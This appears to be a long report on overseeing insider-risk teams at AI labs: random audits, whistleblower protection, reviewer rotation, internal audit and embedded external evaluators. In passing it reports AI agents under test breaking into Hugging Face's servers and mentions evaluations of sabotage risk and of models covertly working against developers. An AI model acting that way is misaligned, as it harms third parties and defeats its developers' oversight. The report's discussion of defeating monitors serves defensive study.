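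False reports that a plant met the standard fell by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent, and the plants under the new rules cut their pollution. This is strong evidence that watchers respond to random checks and better incentives, even where false reporting had been routine. But the trial changed the auditors' selection, pay and supervision together, so the effect of the random checks can't be separated from the rest. The researchers also judged the auditors' honesty by comparing their reports with the colleges' readings, which made the colleges the final check.

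Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect of audit probability alone. He worked with 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally inspected about 4 per cent of such projects. In a randomly selected group of villages, officials learned before construction that an audit was certain. Olken's engineers later dug samples from the roads, priced the materials and labour, and compared the result with what each village claimed to have spent. They also built four short test roads to measure how much sand and gravel is normally lost without theft.

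About 24 per cent of spending was missing on average, and the certainty of an audit cut the missing share by about eight percentage points. This was encouraging, because Olken had thought that corrupt auditors might take a share of the stolen money. But almost 20 per cent was still missing in the villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors mostly found faults in procedure instead of proof of theft, and prosecutions were rare. Deterrence depends on the chance of a serious penalty, which was much lower than the 100 per cent chance of an audit.

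The audited officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some of them replaced one form of corruption with another. If a lab samples only privileged sessions, abuse could similarly move to closed alerts or to exceptions in the detection rules, so the lab should sample those too.

Brazil comes closest to a true lottery. Since 2003 its federal government has used public draws to select municipalities and then audited how they spent federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared municipalities that had already been audited with others facing their first audit. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made legal action 20 per cent more likely. The 8 per cent is relative to the existing level of corruption, so the reduction is smaller than the eight percentage points Olken found. Avis and his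 co-authors attribute most of the reduction in Brazil to fear of consequences other than losing elections, such as legal action. Their comparison captures only the added effect of having been audited, and the lottery may have deterred the other municipalities too, since every eligible municipality could be drawn.

The Indonesian result is probably the most useful warning for a lab. Adding reviews will achieve less than the sampling formula implies if reviewers seldom find proof or the lab seldom acts on it.

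### Protecting people who report

A lab also learns about abuse from its staff, and random review can make it safer for them to report it. Suppose an administrator gives himself access to restricted files, and the only colleague who knows is considering whether to report him. If the lab investigates only after reports, he will know from any inquiry that she reported him. He can threaten to ruin her career if an inquiry begins, and he won't have to carry out the threat if it keeps her quiet.

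*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) shows that the lab can weaken the administrator's threat to retaliate against his colleague by also opening some inquiries without a report. He would then have to retaliate even after inquiries she had nothing to do with, and retaliating would hurt him too. The strength of the threat depends on the ratio between the rate of inquiries with a report and the rate without one. The table assumes that he thought there was a 10 per cent chance she would report him.

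| Inquiry rate after a report | Inquiry rate without a report | Ratio | Chance that she reported him, given an inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 92% |
| 100% | 33% | 3 | 25% |
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |

The last two policies protect her equally well, but the third requires far fewer inquiries into people whom nobody has accused. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore argue that it may be best not to investigate every report. A lab could hardly ignore a credible report that someone was stealing model weights, so it would instead have to investigate more people whom nobody has accused.

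They also warn against taking a lack of complaints as evidence of good behaviour. One study found that 99.1 per cent of feedback was positive on eBay, where people could retaliate against a bad rating. They suggest first making people safe enough to complain, then raising both rates of inquiry while keeping their ratio constant, so that a change in the number of reports reflects a change in behaviour and not in people's willingness to speak.

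The theory has limits in an office, where the same cover also protects a malicious colleague who makes false reports. Inquiries also have to be painless for honest people, or they have less reason to be honest. Random review suits this because an administrator with 100 sessions a month will have about five reviewed anyway and may not notice a sixth. But if he has the seed, he can work out that the sixth was not in the random sample and guess that someone reported it, so the lab has another reason to keep the seed from the people under review.

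Reporting channels also need protection from the people being reported on. Olken gave villagers anonymous comment forms, which reduced missing spending only when schools handed them out. When village officials could influence who received the forms, they could steer forms to their supporters. For the same reason, a lab's security team shouldn't run the only hotline for complaints about that team.

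### The seed, the list and the people who know the tests

Random selection is the easiest part to secure. Parties who don't trust each other to generate the random seed can each choose a secret number and send the others its hash. Once everyone has sent a hash, they reveal the numbers and add them up to make the seed. The result is unpredictable if at least one party is honest, but the lab needs a rule for anyone who refuses to reveal a number after seeing the others.

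The list of sessions is harder to trust, because the logs may leave some out and a random sample can't include those. An engineer can also lower his chance of being reviewed by never signing out, which makes a whole month of his work a single entry with a 5 per cent chance of selection. The lab can prevent this by dividing long sessions into hours and sampling the hours.

The people who plan the tests need the most scrutiny. Before each test, the planner should write down who will do what and when, and send a hash of this plan to a witness. A thief could not then claim, as Nickolas Sharp did, to have been running a security drill, because no witness would hold a hash of the plan.

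The lab can also divide the tests between two planners, neither of whom knows the other's tests. If a reviewer catches all twenty of one planner's tests but only eight of the other's, the lab should ask whether the first planner has been tipping the reviewer off. This doesn't work if both planners tip the reviewer off, or if both answer to an executive who can demand to see their plans.

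## Rotating the people who review

A planner who warns a reviewer about a test has to trust her to keep quiet, and that trust usually takes time to build. Rotation moves staff to new posts on a schedule, so they have less time to build it. It also hands each person's old work to someone with no reason to defend it. If the friendly analyst changes posts in June, her successor may read the alert about the forty gigabytes and ask why she closed it.

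A lab can do this in several ways, which interrupt different things.

| Form of rotation | What it interrupts | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Moving analysts to other cases or groups of staff | An analyst's dealings with the people she monitors | Her ties to the other analysts |
| Replacing the head of the team | The head's control over which cases the team pursues | The analysts and their habits |
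| Compulsory leave, while someone else does the work | Concealment that needs regular attention | Everything, once she returns |
| Changing the outside audit firm | The firm's wish to keep a client and defend its past reports | The lab's own staff and records |

Banks commonly require people in sensitive posts to take two consecutive weeks off each year. Suppose the analyst's friend sets off an alert once a month and she closes it each time. A two-week absence gives roughly an even chance that one of these alerts will reach her stand-in. The lab has to suspend her account while she is away so that she can't close the alert from home. It should also give her little notice of the dates, because otherwise she can tell her friend to stop for those two weeks. Mandatory leave costs little, but it would probably not expose a one-off theft that she covered up months earlier.

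### How rotation weakens a bribe

Neither party to a bribe can enforce it in court, so they often keep their word only because they expect to deal with each other again. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999, working paper; journal version 2004) tested what happens without that expectation. Students in Bonn played 30 rounds of a game whose instructions never mentioned bribery. One player, as a firm, could send up to 9 talers, the game's currency, to another, as an official, who received three times that amount. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid each of them 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30. A corrupt decision also cost each of the 16 other participants 3 talers. Whenever an official accepted a bribe, both players ran a 0.3 per cent risk of losing all their earnings.

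Suppose the firm sends 6 talers. The official finishes the round with 48 talers if she does what the firm wants, but with 54 if she takes the money and decides honestly. She therefore earns more by cheating the firm, unless she loses later bribes as a result. An honest round without a bribe brings her only 36, so one more bribe on the same terms would more than make up for the 6 talers she gives up by doing what the firm wants.

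Abbink compared 18 fixed pairs with nine groups whose members changed partners at random every round. With rotation, the average bribe offered fell by 44 per cent, from 2.93 to 1.65 talers, and corrupt decisions fell by two thirds, from 43.3 to 14.3 per cent of rounds. Officials were no more likely to refuse a bribe, but they were more likely to take the money without returning the favour. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found the same behaviour in both countries. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning the favour. In that study, rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer corrupt decisions.

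These effects are large, but they were measured among anonymous players who could not recognise a partner from an earlier round. A researcher at a lab can find out within a day who the new analyst is, and may sit next to her. Some customs services move officials between offices, a practice that U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* reviews, but a lab may have only one security office. Rotation also does nothing about friendships that began outside work.

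### What a successor can find

Even an analyst who isn't corrupt may leave her own bad decision alone, because reopening an alert she closed by mistake would show that she was wrong. Loan officers have the same problem when a company they recommended gets into trouble. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008; final version 2010) studied 100 loan officers and 1,248 companies at a large bank in Argentina. The bank's policy was to give each company a new officer after about three years, and officers rated their companies' credit risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5.

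The ratings became too optimistic during the first two years. By the end of the second year, companies that an officer rated 2 were no more likely to default than those rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings of the same companies. By the end of the third year, when a handover was near, the difference was 28 percentage points. Ratings that a computer produced from the companies' accounts and payment records showed no such pattern. Officers' ratings also became more accurate when the bank did not replace the officer that year, so the officers were responding to the prospect of a successor.

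Their careers explain why. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage 15 per cent fewer companies. But if she kept quiet and her successor exposed the problem, the damage to her career was two to four times as great. The successor lost nothing by reporting bad news in the first six months. Hertzberg and colleagues found no effect on the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled. A handover would therefore probably have little influence on a lab's most senior analyst.

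A lab can create the same incentive by letting analysts reopen their own cases without penalty in the month before a handover, and treating errors more seriously if the successor finds them. But the successor must be able to prove what she finds. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied an Indian bank that also moved its officers after three years. The bank made one-year loans to farmers who kept no accounts, so officers relied on their own impressions of a borrower. Nobody could tell afterwards whether a bad loan was the fault of the officer who made it or the one who took it over. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10 per cent more likely to default than earlier ones, and those made in the last month were 22 per cent more likely.

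The Indian officers seem to have taken less care over loans that a successor would soon take over. Loans that an officer expected to hand over but ended up keeping also did worse, which a successor's inexperience can't easily explain. Yet near the end of their terms, the same officers lent less often to people with past defaults, which any successor could look up. On an insider-risk team, a reviewer's note that "I spoke to him and he seemed honest" is as hard to check as a loan officer's impression of a farmer. The lab should require every closed alert to cite something a successor can verify, such as the approved request that explains a transfer.

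### Changing audit partners and audit firms

Accounting regulators have tried rotation on a larger scale. American rules require the partner in charge of a company's audit to hand over after five years. European regulators require companies to change audit firms as well as partners, as Pettinicchio (2020) explains in *Empirical evidence*.

Results from China resemble those from the Argentine bank. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014) found that auditors corrected companies' accounts more often in a partner's last year before a compulsory handover, and again in the successor's first year. ACCA (2018) reports no evidence that successors reversed the final-year corrections, so the corrections probably weren't just differences of opinion.

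American data are less encouraging. Gipper, Hail and Leuz's *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* used confidential records from the audit regulator, covering 3,300 clients and 2,385 mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020). It found no evidence on average that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. It also found that firms prepared for each change by having the next partner "shadow" the current one. This may limit disruption, but a successor who learns the job from her predecessor may also learn to overlook the same things.

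Changing the whole firm takes more work. Italy has long required it, and *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio) found that new auditors there worked 17 per cent more hours than normal in their first year. Even so, the quality of the audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later. *Mandatory audit firm rotation and audit quality* (Cameran and Prencipe, 2016) found that auditors became more cautious in the last three years before a compulsory change. Experience with the client could explain both results, but so could the coming arrival of a successor.

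Keeping the same auditor for many years does seem to weaken oversight. Singer and Zhang found that misstatements in company accounts lasted about 18 per cent longer after ten years with the same audit firm than after one (summarised in CPA Practice Advisor, 2018). A misstatement that would have lasted 24 months under a new auditor would last about 28. Beyond ten years, they found no significant relation between the auditor's tenure and how long misstatements lasted.

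*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), an earlier version of the American study, found that changes of firm and unscheduled changes of partner were more disruptive than scheduled partner handovers. On this evidence, a lab has a better case for rotating individual reviewers than for frequently changing its outside firm. The evidence is limited, because financial auditors look for misleading accounts, which are not much like stolen model weights, and researchers have to measure audit quality indirectly.

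### What the watched learn about a watcher

Staff also learn about the people who monitor them. In *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020), a monitor either can detect misconduct or can't, and at first nobody knows which, including her. Each time someone misbehaves and gets away with it, both that person and the monitor have more reason to think she can't detect it.

Suppose an engineer who is misusing his systems thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the analyst understands them well enough to catch him. If she does understand them, she has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the misuse in any month. He starts with odds of 4 to 1 that she understands them, and each month he goes undetected multiplies those odds by 0.7. At the start, he sees a 24 per cent chance of being caught in the following month. After six months undetected, he puts the chance that she understands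 his systems at 32 per cent and the chance of being caught in the following month at under 10 per cent. After a year, those figures are 5 per cent and less than 2 per cent.

If the engineer gains $10,000 a month from the misuse and would lose $80,000 if caught, his expected penalty is p × 0.3 × $80,000, where p is the chance that the analyst is able and 0.3 is the chance that an able analyst catches him. An engineer who thought only about the current month would offend when p was below 42 per cent. If the analyst keeps her skills up to date, a more patient engineer would start offending at a higher p, because if he gets away with it he also learns that he can probably do it again. If her skills are decaying, he may prefer to wait.

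In the model, nobody misbehaves while the reviewer's reputation is high, so she catches nobody, earns no reward and stops keeping up with the systems. Her reputation slips until the engineer decides to test her. She then has a reason to make an effort, but if she keeps finding nothing, she eventually concludes that she can't detect misbehavior and gives up.

Replacing her after six months would return his estimate to 80 per cent, if he began with the same opinion of her successor. He would also have less reason to test her, because what he learned would soon be useless. The model has many equilibria, and Marinovic and Szydlowski prove that a term limit can reduce misconduct in the worst of them. They also find that, for a middle range of rewards, monitors refuse bribes at first but accept them after a long run without detections. By then the culprit expects to go undetected for a long time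 and will pay more to protect the arrangement.

Marinovic and Szydlowski did not test this on data, and their argument assumes that engineers don't yet know how able the new monitor is. An engineer who escaped detection because of a gap in the rules will expect to escape the next analyst too. The new analyst should therefore review the detection rules and their exceptions as well as the cases. If engineers think that newcomers understand less, a change of analyst could even encourage misconduct.

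### Rotation in a team of six

Suppose six analysts work in pairs. One pair monitors researchers, another monitors the engineers who run the infrastructure, and the last monitors executives and the security department. If each analyst changes areas every two years, and the members of a pair change in alternate years, every pair includes someone with at least a year's experience of its area, and no two analysts stay paired for more than a year at a time.

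The table assumes a newcomer works at half speed for three months and spends another two weeks rereading old cases, so each move takes two months of one analyst's time. The last column assumes every move brings in someone new from outside the team.

| Time in each post | Moves a year | Share of the team's time lost | People who have held access after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 | 33% | 126 |
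| 1 year | 6 | 17% | 66 |
| 2 years | 3 | 8% | 36 |
| 3 years | 2 | 6% | 26 |

Two years is probably the shortest interval such a team could sustain. Few people can read a lab's systems well enough to do the job, so most moves will have to be within the team. This gives no new people access, but after four years every analyst will have begun work in all three areas, and the six will know each other very well. As a compromise, the lab could bring in one outsider a year, so that 16 people would have had access after ten years. If each had a 1 per cent chance of selling what they knew, the chance that at least one did would be about 15 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for 36 people.

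A former analyst will remember which activity sets off an alert even after the lab cancels her account, so the lab should change the most important thresholds after she leaves. The head of the team could serve a single fixed term of perhaps four years, since a new head has to learn all three areas and has no partner to cover for her.

At a handover, a team loses knowledge, much of which was never written down. An experienced analyst knows which researchers copy large files at night before a deadline and which server's clock is wrong. She may also have suspicions too weak to justify opening a case. The lab can ask her to record these suspicions and her reasons for them where the people she suspects can't read them.

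Her successor can't reread every alert she closed. If the team closes 300 alerts a week, each analyst closes about 5,000 in two years. At fifteen minutes per alert, her successor can reread about 320 in two weeks. The successor should start with every alert that involved model weights or other restricted files, which would include the alert about the friend's forty gigabytes, and choose the rest at random.

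### Signs that rotation has failed

A busy lab is likely to drop the review of closed cases first, because new alerts look more urgent. Rotation then still ends the old reviewer's relationship with the people they reviewed, but it doesn't reveal past problems. The lab should record how many cases each successor reread and reopened. If several successors in a row reopened none, it should have someone else reread part of the same sample.

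Another bad sign is a reviewer choosing her own successor. She may mean well, since she knows who is capable, but she can pick a friend or someone junior who owes her the promotion. The two should overlap for a few days so the newcomer can learn the systems, but the newcomer should reread the closed cases without her.

Exceptions for indispensable staff are harder to refuse. If only one engineer understands the log store, he has a good argument for staying in his post, but he is also the person best placed to hide something in the logs. A lab can let him stay for six months on condition that he trains a second person. Granting another extension after that would in effect exempt the lab's most powerful post from rotation.

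Reviewers may also return to their old posts. Chinese rules let an audit partner return to a client after two years away. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that partners were more likely to return to clients whose accounts had needed larger corrections just before the two years ended. Some of these clients may have wanted a more lenient auditor back. A lab should ask who requested an analyst's return, especially if her successor had been finding problems.

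### Who sets the schedule

Whoever controls the rotation can remove an analyst from an inquiry without accusing or bribing her, by promoting her in the middle of the case. Her replacement will need months to catch up. The same person can keep a friendly analyst in place by calling her indispensable, or assign the least experienced analyst to monitor executives.

The head of security should not control the rotation schedule. A board committee could approve the dates two years ahead and send a hash of the schedule to the witnesses who hold the lab's log hashes, so that nobody can pass off a sudden move as planned. The lab could use dice to decide which qualified analyst goes where, and require the committee's consent to move anyone who has an open case.

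Somebody still has to decide who is qualified, and with six analysts there may be only two candidates for a given post. The committee will probably have to rely on the head of security's judgment, unless it has an adviser who knows the systems and doesn't work for him.

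## Bringing in auditors from outside the company

A board committee that sets a rotation schedule or settles a dispute between two teams needs an adviser who understands the lab's systems and doesn't work for the head of security. Large companies usually get this advice from internal audit, a team inside the company that checks its controls and reports to the board instead of to management. Internal audit is the most independent check a lab can have without bringing in outsiders.

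### Internal audit

Suppose an internal auditor checks the insider-risk team. She takes the list of last quarter's alerts directly from the monitoring software, so that the team can't leave any out. She reinvestigates every closed alert that involved restricted files, plus a random sample of the rest. When she reaches the alert about the forty gigabytes, she asks the analyst which approved request explains the copying, and there isn't one. The head of security can reply to her report, but he can't edit it before the board reads it.

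*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out four choices a lab has to make. The last column of the table lists suggested choices for checking a security team.

| Choice | Options | For an audit of the security team |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI models; the systems around them; governance | The systems, which include access controls, logs, monitoring and the protection of weights |
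| Sourcing | In-house staff; an in-house head with outside specialists; an outside firm | An in-house head with outside specialists, who have no colleagues to protect |
| Frequency | Yearly; every three or six months; after an incident; continuous | Every three months, and after any serious incident |
| Access | Policies; procedures; interviews and incident records; logs and code | Logs and closed cases, because policies describe only what staff are meant to do |

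Gomez and colleagues expect an audit of these systems to cost less than an audit of the models, because ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills. Its findings also stay accurate for longer, since labs change their logging and access controls less often than their models. A yearly audit would still be too infrequent. They cite a figure of about 110 days between major model releases, so roughly three releases would fall between audits, and each may bring new accounts and new exceptions to the monitoring rules.

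The weakness of internal audit is that the auditor is still an employee. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how this has gone in other industries. Reporting to the board protects the auditor from the head of security but much less from a founder who controls the board, and her salary and shares still depend on the company's success. Gomez and colleagues accept that in-house teams raise more doubts about independence than outside firms do, and present internal audit as a complement to external evaluation. A lab probably needs both, because employees can see more of what happens inside the company, while outsiders are freer to report what they find.

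### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade outside audits on four levels, according to how much a reader can safely conclude from them. The last column of the table applies these levels to the friendly analyst.

| Level | How the auditor works | Status in January 2026 | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mostly examines a particular AI system | The best current practice | The closed alert, because she never looks at the security team |
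| 2 | Sees more internal information, relies less on the company's word and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading labs | The closed alert, if the security team chose which cases to show her |
| 3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible | A theft hidden by whoever runs the monitoring |
| 4 | Can rule out deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible | Minor abuse, such as reading a colleague's messages |

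Level 4 is needed because an auditor at level 3 cannot rule out serious deception. Even if she could, she would depend on monitoring that had recorded the copying, and her readers would depend on her honesty and competence. Brundage and colleagues call both of the top levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now, and they want governments, philanthropists and the labs to pay for research that might make them practical and affordable. A lab that presents its outside audit today as proof that nobody inside is deceiving anyone is therefore claiming more than any auditor can prove.

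Existing reviews suggest that outside auditors take a lot on trust. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed several of the AI company Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but the reviewers still had to assume that many of the company's answers were given in good faith. Their methods would not have worked against a company that was trying to game the review.

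Such reviews can still produce findings unfavorable to the company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case about the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on what changed.

An audit of the insider-risk team alone need not be expensive. A team that closes 300 alerts a week would close 15,600 a year. Rereading them all at fifteen minutes each would take 3,900 hours, or a year's work for between two and three outside auditors. At $300,000 per auditor, this would cost the lab about $700,000 a year. A single auditor could reread more than 40% of the alerts.

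### What the labs promised and what they signed

Outside auditing of AI labs expanded quickly after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let METR staff and a contractor from the safety non-profit Redwood Research work in its offices for six days to study its models' behaviour, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

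In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. At the end of the month, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. It adds that evaluators have little bargaining power as long as there are no uniform rules.

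Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. The top tier adds employee-like access.

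METR is in the top tier, and six of its staff have had desks at Anthropic since October. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and try to make them misbehave.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind and assess the company's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI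 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

The table compares the terms of two teams, each with six people.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers' control |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods, and whatever OpenAI withholds to protect security or intellectual property |
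| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only staff whom OpenAI has approved, unless OpenAI agrees to others |
| Publishing | No veto, but narrowly defined redactions | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence shown |
| If they disagree | METR can question redactions publicly | Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions |

METR's terms come close to what Amodei promised, except that they exclude model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that when enough is at stake, Anthropic generally tries to share the architecture too, after internal approval.

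OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

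OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. It expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz is glad that the company has voluntarily gone this far, but he sees the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Apollo's pilot lasts only four months, so its successor will be a better test of OpenAI's intentions.

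### Whether any mandate covers the insider-risk team

OpenAI's four agreements cover models, training runs and safeguards. METR's assessment of monitoring at OpenAI covers software that watches AI systems, not the people who watch staff. At Anthropic, METR may publish on the company's "practices", which a determined evaluator could read to include the security team. But METR's team has the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, who would not ordinarily need to read personnel investigations.

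The law doesn't fill the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use outside assessors and how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. It doesn't require them to have an auditor check that the description is true. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should make someone responsible for telling the board whether risk controls are adequate, but Gomez and colleagues point out that each company can decide who that is.

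Brundage and colleagues would include information security, particularly model theft, in every lab's overall audits. A lab that accepts this should name the insider-risk team in the contract, because a six-person audit team examining a whole company will otherwise start with the models. The table gives a possible mandate based on the five powers that watchers hold.

| Power | What the auditor needs | What she does with it |
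|---|---|---|
| See | The log of the team's own searches | Asks which open case justified each search in a sample |
| Alter or delete | Root hashes from the outside witnesses | Checks that the log has only grown |
| Suppress an alert | Closed alerts and the list of rule exceptions | Reinvestigates a sample from the original activity |
| Accuse falsely | Case files, including dropped cases | Interviews some of the accused without the team present |
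| Choose what is recorded | Invoices and purchase records for servers | Looks for servers that send no logs |

Most of these tests take ordinary audit skills. For interviews with the accused, the auditor will also need a lawyer's advice and a promise of confidentiality that the lab can't override, since the interviews may touch on health, debts or family trouble.

It is reasonable to worry that there will be too few outside auditors. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Suzu Labs does security testing, so he has some interest in saying that more testing is necessary. The arithmetic above suggests that he is right about a whole lab, but that two or three people could cover one small team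 properly.

### Selecting, paying and dismissing the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable, even if the companies have chosen well, as most observers seem to think they have.

Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from a lab and normally has a 90 per cent chance of renewal each year. If V is the expected value of a renewed contract in millions of dollars, it equals one year's fee plus a 90 per cent chance of another renewal, so V = 3 + 0.9V and the contract is worth $30 million. If a harsh report cuts her chance at the next renewal to 50 per cent, it costs her 0.4 × $30 million, or $12 million, which is four years' fees. If she had a fixed term that the lab could neither shorten nor renew, a harsh report would cost her no fees from this lab, though it might still deter other labs from hiring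 her.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms. Labs could pay into a common fund that assigns auditors at random and pays them a fixed fee, as in the Gujarat trial.

Outside auditors are currently funded in different ways. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their partnership, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run. METR funds its own work and says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence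 because it has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter in September that set three minimum conditions for an embedded evaluator. AI companies should not own or govern it, it should have no other significant business with them, and its pay should not depend on what it finds. Accenture has trouble meeting the second condition, since it also helps clients adopt Anthropic's models under a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025. METR appears to meet all three. But access can influence an evaluator as pay can, because an evaluator that no lab admits has much less to publish.

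The auditor also needs an account on the lab's systems, and the identity administrator who creates it may be one of the people she has come to check. He could leave her out of a group that has access to the relevant files, and she might never know they exist. If she uses a company laptop, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, the monitoring software may report her activity to the insider-risk team, who could then see which closed alerts she had opened. The contract should list the systems she can enter, so that she can test her access to each one herself. She should keep her notes on her own machine, and somebody outside the security department should review the monitoring of her account.

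Someone outside the company also needs to check its redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, so METR could tell readers whether the cuts in the public version were reasonable. This lets readers learn whether a cut hides something important without learning what it hides. The check can't cover material that the company also withheld from the auditor.

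A lab's power to dismiss its auditor gets less attention than its power to redact the auditor's report, but it may matter more. An American public company that changes its financial auditor must announce the change within days and disclose recent disagreements with the auditor. The departing auditor then files a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. A lab could adopt the same rule in its contract with an auditor. The contract could also require the board's consent to end an audit early, and let the auditor make a final statement that the lab can redact only on the usual narrow grounds.

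### The case for secrecy

Labs have serious reasons to restrict what auditors see. In a post summarised by Clubic, Anthropic says that some information would help malicious actors and that details of training and computing power are trade secrets. It excludes model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even an honest evaluator would still know the architecture while working for a rival.

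Auditors are also targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen an API key, a credential that lets software use an AI model, and had later probed the organisation systematically. The key gave access only to public models. A theft from an auditor that held a full copy of an insider-risk log could expose much more, including the names of everyone under suspicion.

Evaluators reply that the information a company wants to keep secret is often what they need to assess the risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who tested only finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it.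 An auditor can't judge those from a polished summary. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of what auditors could not see and what the company had redacted.

Both sides can gain by exaggerating, since a lab can call an embarrassing fact a trade secret and an evaluator gains influence with more access. But the disagreement is narrower than it looks for the insider-risk team, because an auditor who wants to know why an analyst closed an alert needs the file's name, its classification and the approval for copying it, and hardly ever needs to open the file. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, which would cover most of the remaining cases.

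### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors get much of their information from staff, and the insider-risk team can investigate the staff who talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

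The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said that investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had hired as a contractor for its inquiry. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set the messaging app Signal to delete their chats with him automatically. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

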